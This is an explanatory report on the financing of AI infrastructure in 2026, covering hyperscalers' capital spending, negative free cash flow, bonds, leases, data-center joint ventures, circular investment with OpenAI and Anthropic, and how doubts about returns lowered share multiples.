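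### Why revenue growth may not become profit

The payback condition accounts for profit only through the required return, so high-cost revenue does little to meet it. J.P. Morgan Asset Management wrote in January that many leading models lost money on each interaction. A laboratory can triple its revenue and still lose money if its computing bill triples too. The data center owner is better placed because it collects that bill as revenue, but it depends on the laboratory being able to keep paying.

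Falling prices are a further risk. St. Amant and colleagues note that the price of AI output at any given level of ability keeps falling, so costs must fall at least as fast for the same investment to earn the same return. Much of the cost is the purchase price of the chips. Once the owner has bought them, it can't reduce that cost and can only get more work out of each chip or sell more valuable work. In 2024, Cahn expected competition among many suppliers of AI computing to push its price down toward running costs, as happens with airlines. The 2026 shortage instead raised H100 rents, but Cahn's argument would apply again once capacity was plentiful.

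Some AI spending may be worthwhile without bringing in new revenue. Brightman argues that Amazon needs AI to keep its cloud customers and that Alphabet needs it to protect search. If AI prevents a company from losing $20 billion of sales, the investment has earned a return. But this is less attractive to shareholders than the growth the companies forecast, because it means spending hundreds of billions of dollars to keep profits they already had. The return is also nearly impossible to verify, because no one can observe what the company would have earned without AI.

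## How the spending is paid for: cash flow and debt

A data center may earn back its cost over five years, but its owner has to pay for it at the start. In 2025 each of the four hyperscalers generated enough cash from its operations to cover its capital expenditure. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned more capital expenditure for 2026 than the cash their operations had generated in 2025, and by the third quarter all three had negative free cash flow. They turned to bonds, leases and deals in which outside investors own the data center, and Alphabet also sold new shares.

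### How operating profit can rise while free cash flow collapses

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating income, which is profit before interest, tax and gains or losses on investments, rose 30% from a year earlier to $40.6 billion, while its free cash flow fell from $24.5 billion to minus $9.1 billion. The table shows how net income becomes free cash flow, in billions of dollars, using figures from Alphabet's accounts reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The line for other adjustments is the remainder.

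| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net income | 26.5 |
| Add depreciation, which used no cash in the quarter | +8.4 |
| Add employees' pay in the form of shares | +8.6 |
| Add losses on investments in other companies | +9.0 |
| Other adjustments | +7.2 |
| Subtract cash tied up in inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items | −17.4 |
| Operating cash flow | 42.3 |
| Subtract capital expenditure | −51.4 |
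| Free cash flow | −9.1 |

Alphabet paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment but deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from profit. Most of that depreciation was on assets bought in earlier years, when it was spending far less. If the new purchases had Microsoft's mix, with two-thirds depreciated over six years and one-third over 15, they would reduce profit by about $1.7 billion in each later quarter.

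Those later charges accumulate. If Alphabet kept spending $51.4 billion every quarter on the same mix of purchases, depreciation on them would reach about $41 billion a quarter after six years, about $33 billion more than its total depreciation now. That increase equals four-fifths of Alphabet's current quarterly operating income, so the company would need much more revenue to keep its profit where it is.

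Free cash flow fell mostly because capital expenditure rose by $27.4 billion from a year earlier. Operating cash flow also fell, by $6.1 billion, because the items in the table's working-capital line used $17.4 billion of cash after contributing $3.8 billion a year before. Alphabet had also put $11 billion into inventory in the first nine months of 2026, while it was selling complete systems built on its own AI chips. If the inventory is mainly that hardware, part of Alphabet's AI spending does not appear in its capital expenditure.

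A profitable company can have negative free cash flow, as a retailer would if it opened profitable shops very quickly. But it then has to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and shareholders, which makes it more dependent on their confidence.

### From a surplus of $205 billion to a shortfall

The next table shows, in billions of dollars, what investors could calculate in March 2026. The 2025 figures come from the companies' accounts, and Microsoft's are the sum of four fiscal quarters. The last column is each company's 2025 operating cash flow minus its planned capex, which assumes no growth in cash flow.

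| Company | Operating cash flow, 2025 | Capex, 2025 | Free cash flow, 2025 | Planned capex, 2026 | Free cash flow without growth, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 165 | 91 | 73 | 180 | −15 |
| Amazon | 140 | 128 | 11 | 200 | −61 |
| Meta | 116 | 72 | 44 | 125 | −9 |
| Microsoft | 160 | 83 | 77 | about 116 | 44 |
| Total | 580 | 375 | 205 | about 621 | −41 |

Amazon reports capex net of incentives and equipment sales, which lowers its 2025 figure from $131.8 billion to $128.3 billion. Microsoft's planned capex of about $145 billion includes finance leases, so the table counts only 80% of it, the share of its capex that Microsoft paid in cash in the last quarter of 2025.

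The last column is too pessimistic as a forecast because operating cash flow was growing. It shows how much growth each company needed to avoid a shortfall: about 9% at Alphabet, 8% at Meta and 43% at Amazon. Analysts' forecasts included growth in operating cash flow. In February, CNBC reported that Morgan Stanley expected Amazon to have negative free cash flow of almost $17 billion in 2026, while Bank of America expected negative $28 billion. Analysts expected Meta's free cash flow to fall 83%, to about $7 billion.

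By autumn, operating cash flow had grown roughly as much as the companies needed, but their spending plans had also grown. The figures below cover the 12 months to 30 September 2026, in billions of dollars. Amazon's figures come from its own results, and Alphabet's combine the quarterly figures in Rijo's article.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Free cash flow a year earlier |
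|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 179.5 | 159.8 | 19.7 | about 73 |
| Amazon | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 14.8 |

Alphabet's operating cash flow was 9% above its 2025 level, almost enough to cover the capex it planned in February, but the company had since raised that plan to about $195–205 billion. Amazon had raised its planned capex from $200 billion to $220 billion, and its shortfall over the 12 months was already larger than either bank had forecast for 2026.

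Microsoft was in the best position. It generated almost $183 billion of operating cash flow in its fiscal year to June 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree help wipe $1 trillion*). It was the only one of the four that still had positive free cash flow in the third quarter.

The investors who worried in March that cash would get tighter were right, and most of them underestimated how much. Cash got tighter even though the companies' businesses did well, because managements responded to strong demand by spending more.

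### Buybacks stop and Alphabet sells shares

The easiest way for a company to save cash is to stop buying its own shares, because buybacks, unlike interest payments, are optional. A buyback returns cash to the shareholders who sell and leaves the others with a larger claim on future profit. Meta stopped buying back shares in the last quarter of 2025. Alphabet followed, and bought none in the third quarter of 2026.

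Alphabet also raised $84.8 billion in June 2026 by selling equity, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Alphabet pays no interest on this money and never has to repay it, but existing shareholders must share future profits with the new ones.

The dilution was small, since $84.8 billion was about 2% of Alphabet's value of roughly $4 trillion at late-October prices. Shareholders probably cared more that a company that had been sending them cash was now asking them for it. In the third quarter Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from shares and $28.7 billion from notes, a type of bond. The total was more than four times the quarter's shortfall, so Alphabet was probably also preparing for larger bills ahead.

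### Bonds

A company that sells a bond borrows cash from investors such as pension funds and insurers. It pays them interest, usually at a fixed rate, and repays the full sum on an agreed date. A hyperscaler's ordinary bonds are a claim on the whole company. If Alphabet borrows to build a data center that stands empty, it still owes the interest but can pay it from search advertising revenue. Bond investors therefore take little of the AI risk and accept a low rate, while shareholders bear nearly all of it.

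The Bank of England expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount. That is around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

In 2026 the companies could easily cover the interest on their bonds from cash flow. At an illustrative rate of 5%, $305 billion of bonds costs about $15 billion a year in interest. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft generated roughly $530 billion of operating cash flow in their latest reported 12 months, so even if those three owed all $305 billion, the interest would take about 3% of that cash flow. Several more years of borrowing at this pace would increase the interest bill.

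### Leases

When a hyperscaler leases a data center, someone else pays to build it and the hyperscaler commits to paying rent. Suppose the data center costs $10 billion. If the hyperscaler builds it, free cash flow falls by $10 billion during construction. If it rents for $1 billion a year, the reduction is $1 billion a year, starting when it moves in. Over 15 years it pays $15 billion instead of $10 billion, but its accounts look far better in the years when investors are watching the building program most closely.

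Free cash flow also depends on the type of lease. Rent under an operating lease reduces operating cash flow and therefore free cash flow. Under a finance lease, accounting rules treat most of each payment as repayment of a loan, which appears in a separate part of the cash flow statement. Most companies leave those repayments out of free cash flow, although Meta counts them as capex.

American accounting rules require a tenant to record what it owes on a lease as a liability on its balance sheet once the lease begins. Until then, the commitment appears only in the notes to the accounts, so an investor who looks only at reported debt will miss it. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started, according to its quarterly filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

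### Who pays if demand fails at Hyperion

In some deals, a hyperscaler and outside investors create a separate company, often called a special purpose vehicle, that exists only to borrow money, build one project and rent it out. The best-known example is the deal for Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. Meta announced the deal and its main terms in October 2025.

1. Meta and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a joint venture to own the site. The funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20%.
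2. Investors led by the bond manager Pimco lend about $27 billion through bonds that mature in 2049. The money pays for buildings and long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment.
3. Meta manages construction and rents the finished campus. Its first lease term lasts only four years, with options to extend.
4. The rent covers payments to bondholders, and the owners receive what is left.
5. Meta guarantees part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves and the campus is worth too little, Meta must pay the joint venture a sum up to an agreed maximum.

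The guarantee makes the short lease acceptable to lenders, who would not normally lend for 24 years against four years of rent. Meta keeps the joint venture's debt off its own balance sheet, but it still has to buy the servers, which lose value fastest.

Suppose demand for AI disappoints and Meta decides not to renew. The joint venture owes bondholders $25 billion, but a buyer will pay only $15 billion for the campus. These figures are invented because the real ones would depend on when Meta leaves. If the maximum Meta has to pay were at least $10 billion, it would cover the shortfall and the bondholders would get their money back, but the Blue Owl funds would lose their investment. If the maximum were $8 billion, the bondholders would lose $2 billion.

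| What happens | Meta | Blue Owl's funds | Bondholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta stays but has idle servers | Keeps paying full rent | Keep receiving their share | Receive their payments |
| Meta leaves and the campus holds its value | Owes no guarantee payment | Can sell or find a new tenant | Receive their money from the sale or new rent |
| Meta leaves and the campus loses value | Pays the shortfall up to the maximum | Can lose everything they invested | Lose money only if the guarantee falls short |
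| The campus loses value after year 16 | Owes rent only while it stays | Can lose everything they invested | Depend on the rent and the campus |

Meta therefore still bears much of the risk that AI demand fails, despite the separate company. It has gained an option to leave, and outside investors bear any loss above Meta's maximum. In return, the bonds pay them 6.58%, more than Meta was paying on its own long-term debt.

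Alphabet has also guaranteed other companies' obligations. When a developer's tenant is too young or too indebted for lenders to trust, Alphabet promises to cover the rent if the tenant does not, so that the developer can borrow. Rijo found $98.5 billion of such backstops and guarantees in the filing, for data centers and power equipment.

These guarantees cost Alphabet little while AI demand is strong. Alphabet would have to pay if tenants failed, and several would be most likely to fail together in a slump that also hurt Google Cloud. The $98.5 billion is the most Alphabet could owe, and the company could recover some of it by using the buildings or re-letting them.

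### The third-quarter results and the share prices

Alphabet's free cash flow first turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, at minus $5.9 billion. According to *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026), the company also raised its capex forecast with those results, but its revenue beat expectations by 2.2% and its shares fell only slightly.

The reaction in October was much worse. The day after Alphabet reported its $9.1 billion shortfall, its shares fell 12.64% to $283.82, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates of that day's loss in market value ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion. Google Cloud's revenue had doubled to $30.7 billion, and its profit margin had widened to 36.2%.

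Investors had two reasons to sell. Google Search had grown 12%, below the 15% analysts expected and the previous quarter's 17%. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told clients that Google Cloud had done its job and "the problem is everything else." Luke Lango, an independent analyst, blamed the financing, writing that Alphabet was "now funding the AI buildout with shareholders' money instead of its own cash."

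The comparison with July supports Wagner's explanation, at least in part. Investors already knew in July that free cash flow was negative, and in October Alphabet merely confirmed its spending forecast for 2026. The slowdown in Search was the larger surprise. The two explanations also reinforce each other, because Search pays for much of the construction. Capex in the quarter was $12 billion more than the operating income of Google Services, the division that contains Search and YouTube. While that division was growing quickly, shareholders could expect it to close the gap.

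The gap was also about to widen. To meet its plan for the year, Alphabet had to spend another $63–73 billion in the last quarter. If operating cash flow matched the $52 billion from the same quarter of 2025, the gap would be $11–21 billion. Gerut reported that the company expected capex to rise again in 2027, to $300 billion.

Amazon's results a day later showed the same contrast between profit and cash flow. Quarterly operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion, and AWS grew 39%, its fastest rate in nearly five years. Free cash flow over 12 months was minus $42.4 billion, which Amazon (2026) attributed mainly to a $94.8 billion increase in purchases of property and equipment, primarily for AI.

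Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading, just before a market-wide fall on 30 October. As with Alphabet, cash was only one reason. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the company's total results had missed analysts' expectations and that it gave a cautious holiday-season forecast. Jassy expected AWS to grow about 40% in each of the next two years and said of the new capacity that "customers are gobbling it up."

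### The Bank of England's warning

Central banks had also begun to worry about this borrowing. Because they are responsible for the whole financial system, their concern was who else would be hurt if a large investment boom ended badly. The Financial Policy Committee, which watches for such risks in Britain, warned in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." The Committee thought this made trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread to others.

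The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases, guarantees and future purchases, at more than $4 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, notes that this total covers six companies, because the Bank included Oracle and SpaceX, and that it is not an estimate of losses.

Alphabet's filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, which include chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Future leases and guarantees bring that to $1.15 trillion, excluding debt. If the Bank counted all three in the same way, they make up more than a quarter of the Bank's total.

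The Bank objected that outsiders cannot easily judge whether the companies could meet all these commitments. It singled out special purpose vehicles that rely on hyperscalers' leases and guarantees, and thought the commitments "could come under strain" if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue. It also suspected that AI companies' demand for capital was pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make borrowing more expensive for governments, households and other businesses.

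### Could the companies simply spend less?

One argument against alarm is that these companies earn enough to carry a lot of debt. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its last fiscal year, and Alphabet's operating income was running at more than $160 billion a year. They could also postpone most of their capex, because it goes on expansion. A utility or an airline in the same position would have much less flexibility.

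As a rough estimate, if Alphabet had spent half as much on property and equipment in the third quarter, its free cash flow would have been about $17 billion instead of minus $9 billion. Even without Google Cloud's operating income of about $11 billion, its free cash flow would then have been nearly $6 billion. If Amazon's capex had stayed at its level of a year earlier, its free cash flow over the latest 12 months would have been about $52 billion.

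This argument is weaker if the companies cannot cut spending quickly, and they may not be able to. The commitments that help them secure scarce chips and power also make spending harder to cut in a slump. Alphabet's purchase commitments equal about five years of its operating cash flow. The payments are spread over many years, and some are for things it would buy anyway, but it cannot halve its capex at short notice unless suppliers agree to change the contracts. The rent on new data centers will also start whether or not Alphabet still wants them.

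Spending less would also pass the loss on to others. If Amazon cancels a data center, it saves cash, but the chip supplier loses an order and the developer may be unable to repay its lenders. Some of those lenders are private credit funds or use borrowed money themselves, and they might have to sell other assets. The hyperscalers' ability to cut spending is therefore reassuring for their bondholders, but much less so for everyone who has borrowed expecting them to keep building.

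The Bank's six companies also differ in financial strength. Oracle has far more debt relative to its cash flow than Microsoft or Alphabet, and SpaceX had negative free cash flow too. A forced spending cut at a weaker company is more plausible than a default at any of the four hyperscalers.

In 2026, shareholders of the four companies risked a poor return rather than bankruptcy. The companies could afford the data centers, but bondholders, landlords and new shareholders had gained claims on their future cash flow.

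## Dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic as customers

Customers had signed contracts for much of the capacity the hyperscalers were building, but two young companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, accounted for a large share of those contracts. In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. OpenAI was spending more cash than it earned, so it could honor its contracts only if its revenue grew very fast or investors kept funding it. By autumn, Anthropic was close to covering its costs from sales, but it had promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing.

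### How a backlog becomes revenue

A cloud company records revenue from a contract in its backlog only as it delivers what the customer ordered. If a laboratory signs a $60 billion contract for six years of computing, the company adds $60 billion to its backlog and nothing to its revenue. If it supplies $10 billion of computing in the first year, it records $10 billion of revenue and the contract's share of the backlog falls to $50 billion.

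Microsoft expected to record about a quarter of its backlog, or $156 billion, as revenue within 12 months. That part had grown 39% in a year, while the part due later had grown 156%, so most of the backlog's growth was in revenue more than a year away.

A supplier receives revenue late if it cannot finish a building or get power to it, and may never receive it if the customer runs out of money. Suing a customer with no cash recovers little, so the supplier would probably accept a smaller or slower contract instead.

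Some contracts also let the customer cancel early. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is committed at any time. Under accounting rules, companies generally can't include revenue in their backlog if the customer can cancel without a significant penalty, so a contract's announced value can be much larger than the backlog it creates.

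When a customer stops paying, the supplier loses less than the remaining backlog because it can rent the capacity to someone else. If the laboratory in the example stopped paying after two years, $40 billion of the contract would remain. Other customers paying 60% of the original price would bring in $24 billion, leaving $16 billion in lost revenue. They might pay the full price during a shortage but would pay much less in a glut. The failure of a very large customer could cause a glut.

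### Microsoft's $281 billion from OpenAI

OpenAI accounts for 45% of Microsoft's backlog, or about $281 billion. Most of that dates from OpenAI's restructuring in autumn 2025, when it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter* notes that the total backlog rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in one quarter.

Microsoft also said that its whole backlog grew 110% over the year and that the part from customers other than OpenAI grew 28%. Working backward from those rates gives the following amounts, in billions of dollars.

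| Customer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29 | 281 | 252 |
| Everyone else | 269 | 344 | 75 |
| Total | 298 | 625 | 327 |

OpenAI therefore accounted for about 77% of the increase. "Everyone else" includes Anthropic, which had signed a large contract in November, so the backlog from ordinary businesses grew by less than 28%.

On the January call, Brent Thill of Jefferies told Microsoft's Amy Hood that everyone was concerned about the company's exposure to OpenAI. Hood pointed to the other 55% of the backlog, which she said was larger and more diversified than most competitors' backlogs, and called OpenAI "a great partnership." That portion exceeds a year of Microsoft's total revenue, but its size doesn't affect whether OpenAI can pay.

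Mark Moerdler asked Hood about contracts that end long before the servers' six years are up. She explained that Office subscriptions pull down the average contract length, and that Microsoft had already sold most of the GPUs it was buying for most of their useful life. Contracts with some of the largest customers covered the chips' entire useful life. That greatly reduces the risk that nobody will want a five-year-old chip, but for the chips set aside for OpenAI, Microsoft now depends on OpenAI still being able to pay in year five.

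If OpenAI spread the $281 billion evenly over six years, it would pay Microsoft about $47 billion a year. Its total revenue in 2025 was about $13.1 billion, according to TelecomLive's *OpenAI reduces spending plan by $800 billion*. The actual payments probably start lower and rise, which gives OpenAI more time but requires more revenue later.

### Similar commitments at Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle

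Anthropic is the equivalent customer for Amazon and Alphabet. In its October 2026 filing for an initial public offering, it listed at least $389.9 billion of cloud commitments to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Alphabet's share was $114.5 billion at that point and $121.3 billion a week later (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

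| Supplier | Customer | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | about $281 billion | End of 2025 |
| Alphabet | Anthropic | about $121 billion | November 2026 |
| Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX together | Anthropic | at least $275 billion | October 2026 |
| Oracle | OpenAI | 4.5 gigawatts of capacity | March 2026 |

Anthropic's spending commitment to Google equals half of Google Cloud's backlog at the end of 2025, although that backlog has probably grown since. The figures for Anthropic are what it has promised to spend, and suppliers may count less of that in their backlogs.

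Oracle is more exposed than its position in the table suggests. It already carries so much debt that a delay by OpenAI might force it to borrow more or stop building, while Microsoft could absorb the same delay.

### Following $10 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI and back

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and also sells it computing. The table follows a hypothetical $10 billion investment in which supplying the computing costs Microsoft $6 billion, and OpenAI uses all of that computing to train models that earn nothing that year.

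| Step | Microsoft's accounts | OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft buys $10 billion of new OpenAI shares | Cash falls by 10, and a stake worth 10 appears as an asset | Cash and shareholders' equity rise by 10 |
| OpenAI signs a contract for $10 billion of Azure services | Backlog rises by 10 | The notes to the accounts list a commitment of 10 |
| Microsoft supplies the computing and OpenAI pays | Cash and revenue rise by 10, backlog falls by 10, and costs of 6 reduce cash | Cash falls by 10, and costs rise by 10 |
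| OpenAI reports its loss | The stake falls by 2.7, which is 27% of the loss, and Microsoft deducts 2.7 from profit | The loss is 10 |

Microsoft ends with $10 billion more revenue and $4 billion more operating income. After its share of OpenAI's loss, its profit before tax is $1.3 billion higher. It has $6 billion less cash and a stake in OpenAI recorded at $7.3 billion. In effect, Microsoft has bought the stake with computing that cost $6 billion to supply. That may be a good investment, but no outside customer has paid for any of the computing.

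Microsoft recorded a $7.6 billion gain from OpenAI in the last quarter of 2025, although OpenAI was losing money. After OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft began recording its share of changes in OpenAI's net assets, which are what OpenAI owns minus what it owes. If other investors put $30 billion into OpenAI, its net assets rise by that amount, and Microsoft's 27% share of the increase is $8.1 billion, before adjusting for the reduction in its stake. The gain equaled about a fifth of Microsoft's net income for the quarter, which SiliconANGLE (2026) put at $38.46 billion. Microsoft excludes the gain from its adjusted earnings, but those earnings still include its profit on computing sold to OpenAI.

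Amazon has reported similar gains. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, quotes Amazon attributing most of a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter to its Anthropic shares. Anthropic's rising value lowers its own reported earnings, because the company records a charge when the convertible notes it has issued (debt that can turn into shares) become more valuable. Such charges account for most of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. Neither Amazon's gain nor Anthropic's charge involves cash.

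### How this differs from ordinary supplier credit

Suppliers have long helped customers buy from them, usually by letting them pay later. If Microsoft supplied OpenAI with $10 billion of computing on credit, it would record $10 billion of revenue and an unpaid bill for the same amount. Investors could see that OpenAI had not paid, and OpenAI would owe the money regardless of how its business performed.

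If Microsoft buys shares in OpenAI and OpenAI uses the money to buy computing from Microsoft, the sale appears as fully paid and OpenAI has nothing to repay. Microsoft can gain far more than the price of the computing if OpenAI succeeds, but if OpenAI fails, Microsoft loses both a customer and the value of its stake.

Circular financing overstates outside demand when the customer could not have bought as much without the supplier's money. Suppose an AI lab spends $10 billion on computing, using $7 billion from its own customers, $2 billion from unrelated investors and $1 billion from the supplier. Only the supplier's $1 billion is circular, although the lab's customers have paid for only $7 billion of the computing. If other investors would have provided that $1 billion on the same terms, the supplier's investment has not increased sales.

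By this test, Microsoft's own money covers little of the OpenAI contract. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was spending a total of about $64.6 billion for roughly 13% of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank secures $40B bridge loan to fund its OpenAI bet* (2026). At that average price, Microsoft's 27% would be worth about $134 billion. Tunguz, a technology investor, quotes Microsoft as having "roughly 10x'd" its investment, which suggests that it originally paid something like $13 billion. That is about a twentieth of the $250 billion contract, so OpenAI has to find nearly all the money elsewhere.

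### What investors knew about OpenAI in March 2026

OpenAI burned $8 billion of cash in 2025, slightly less than it had forecast. It told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, far less than the $1.4 trillion its chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned the year before. The two totals may cover different periods, so the real cut may be smaller than $800 billion. OpenAI expected more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, about 21 times its 2025 revenue.

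Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) described the end of plans to expand one campus in Abilene, Texas, after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. In early March, the story spread as broader reports that OpenAI was canceling data centers. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect," but OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, Sachin Katti, confirmed that the company had considered expanding the site further and decided against it, according to Fortune (2026).

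The abandoned expansion was 600 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* explains that the 1.2-gigawatt campus already under construction and Oracle's wider 4.5-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI were both going ahead. The option OpenAI dropped was equal to about 13% of the wider agreement. The dispute over financing was more worrying for investors because it suggested that lenders or partners were hesitating. However, Bloomberg reported that Meta was considering leasing the expansion site.

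On 27 March, the day the Nasdaq 100 entered a correction, SoftBank took out a $40 billion bridge loan from five banks. SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives the loan's main purpose as funding an additional investment of $30 billion in OpenAI. A bridge loan is short-term borrowing that the borrower intends to replace with longer-term financing or repay by selling assets. This one was unsecured and due by 25 March 2027.

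The loan was good news for OpenAI, since $30 billion was almost four times the cash it had burned in 2025. But it was less reassuring as evidence of lasting support, because SoftBank was borrowing for a year to buy shares that might take many years to pay off. The Next Web reported that credit rating agencies were uneasy. Part of Microsoft's future revenue now depended on banks' willingness to lend to SoftBank.

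In March, investors had good reason to doubt that OpenAI could pay for everything it had ordered, although they had no evidence that it was failing to pay.

### Whether the laboratories' own customers can pay for it

The usual reply is that businesses and consumers pay for AI, so the computing contracts do not depend on suppliers funding their own customers. Results for the third quarter of 2026 support this much more for Anthropic than for OpenAI. The two companies' combined revenue was about $27 billion, an annual pace of $108 billion, but their costs were very different. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars unless stated otherwise.

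| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 17.0 |
| Growth from the second quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | 10.9 | 0.6 |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue | $2.09 | $1.03 |

OpenAI's revenue figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and its loss figure comes from Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Anthropic's figures come from its amended filing of 2 November, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

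Anthropic's loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It also spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that its operations generated $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of the year. It earned about $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. Its customers were paying for the computing it used, and circular financing cannot explain those purchases.

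Anthropic's future commitments are harder to judge. By early November, its purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion over about two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments. Spread evenly over 20 years, the $895.4 billion would be about $45 billion a year, well below Anthropic's current annual revenue pace of $68 billion. If most of it falls within ten years, the annual amount would be closer to $90 billion. Keeping the second quarter's ratio of revenue to computing costs would then require nearly $190 billion of annual revenue, about 2.8 times the current pace.

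Anthropic would get there in less than a year if it kept growing 47% a quarter, but its growth had already slowed to that rate from 144% in the second quarter. It also lost about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters to price cuts and discounts. A price war would hurt Anthropic badly, because it could not cut its computing bill to match. Tully calculated that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in its main infrastructure contracts, or $441 billion.

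Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's own backlog in June was $10.8 billion, less than one quarter's revenue. Even when a cloud company has sold a chip to Anthropic for the chip's entire useful life, the money for the later years has to come from customers who may not have committed to buying anything that far ahead.

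Anthropic's reserves should protect its suppliers from a bad year or two, though not from a lasting fall in demand. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its November share offering raised more than $81.3 billion at $83 a share, above the proposed range of $70–78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan in which nearly all the shares were new ones sold by the company itself. If that proportion held, Anthropic had about $225 billion available, or a quarter of its listed commitments.

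OpenAI was still far from covering its costs. Its operating losses over the second and third quarters were $21 billion, so SoftBank's $30 billion would cover less than nine months of losses at that rate. The cash may last somewhat longer, because part of those losses is probably share-based pay, which uses no cash. In October, OpenAI corrected its annualized revenue to about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The lower figure is consistent with its revenue of $10 billion in the quarter and its rapid growth.

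OpenAI was still losing money, but its spending per dollar of revenue fell from about $2.50 in the second quarter to $2.09 in the third. To meet the March forecast of $280 billion of revenue in 2030, it needs to grow by about 65% a year from its third-quarter pace. Revenue had just grown by nearly 50% in three months, so the forecast no longer looked absurd. But until revenue catches up with costs, OpenAI can keep its promises to Microsoft and Oracle only with investors' money.

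## How doubt about future returns lowers a share price today

In March 2026, doubts about whether OpenAI would pay its bills in 2029 were already lowering share prices, even as analysts raised their profit forecasts for the coming year. Both could happen because most of a share's value depends on profits after that year, and the building program had made those profits harder to predict.

### Splitting the price into earnings and a multiple

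A share price equals expected earnings per share times the forward price-to-earnings ratio, which investors call the multiple. This is true by definition, but it separates analysts' forecasts for the coming year from everything else that affects the price.

The table splits the Nasdaq 100's fall this way. It uses the multiples from Vlastelica's *Nasdaq 100 Sinks Into Correction as Big Tech Stocks Keep Falling* (2026) and sets the index at 100 in October.

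| | 29 October 2025 | 27 March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 100 | 89 | −11% |
| Multiple | 28 | 21 | −25% |
| Expected earnings | 3.57 | 4.24 | +19% |

If investors had kept paying 28 times earnings, the index would have risen 19%. Because both multiples are rounded to whole numbers, expected earnings may have risen by anywhere from about 14% to 24%.

Part of the rise came from the five-month shift in the forecast window. Analysts expected the Magnificent Seven's profits to grow 19% in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *NASDAQ-100 Officially Enters Correction Territory* (2026). At that rate, the shift adds about 7.5%. The remaining 10% or so came from analysts raising their forecasts.

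### From future cash to a multiple

A share entitles its owner to part of all the cash the company will ever have available for shareholders. Investors convert future cash into a value today with a discount rate, the yearly return they require. At 8%, $100 due in ten years is worth $46 now. If free cash flow grows at a constant rate forever, the sum of all the future amounts simplifies to:

value = next year's free cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

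Small changes in either rate have large effects.

| Discount rate | Growth rate | Value as a multiple of free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 33 |
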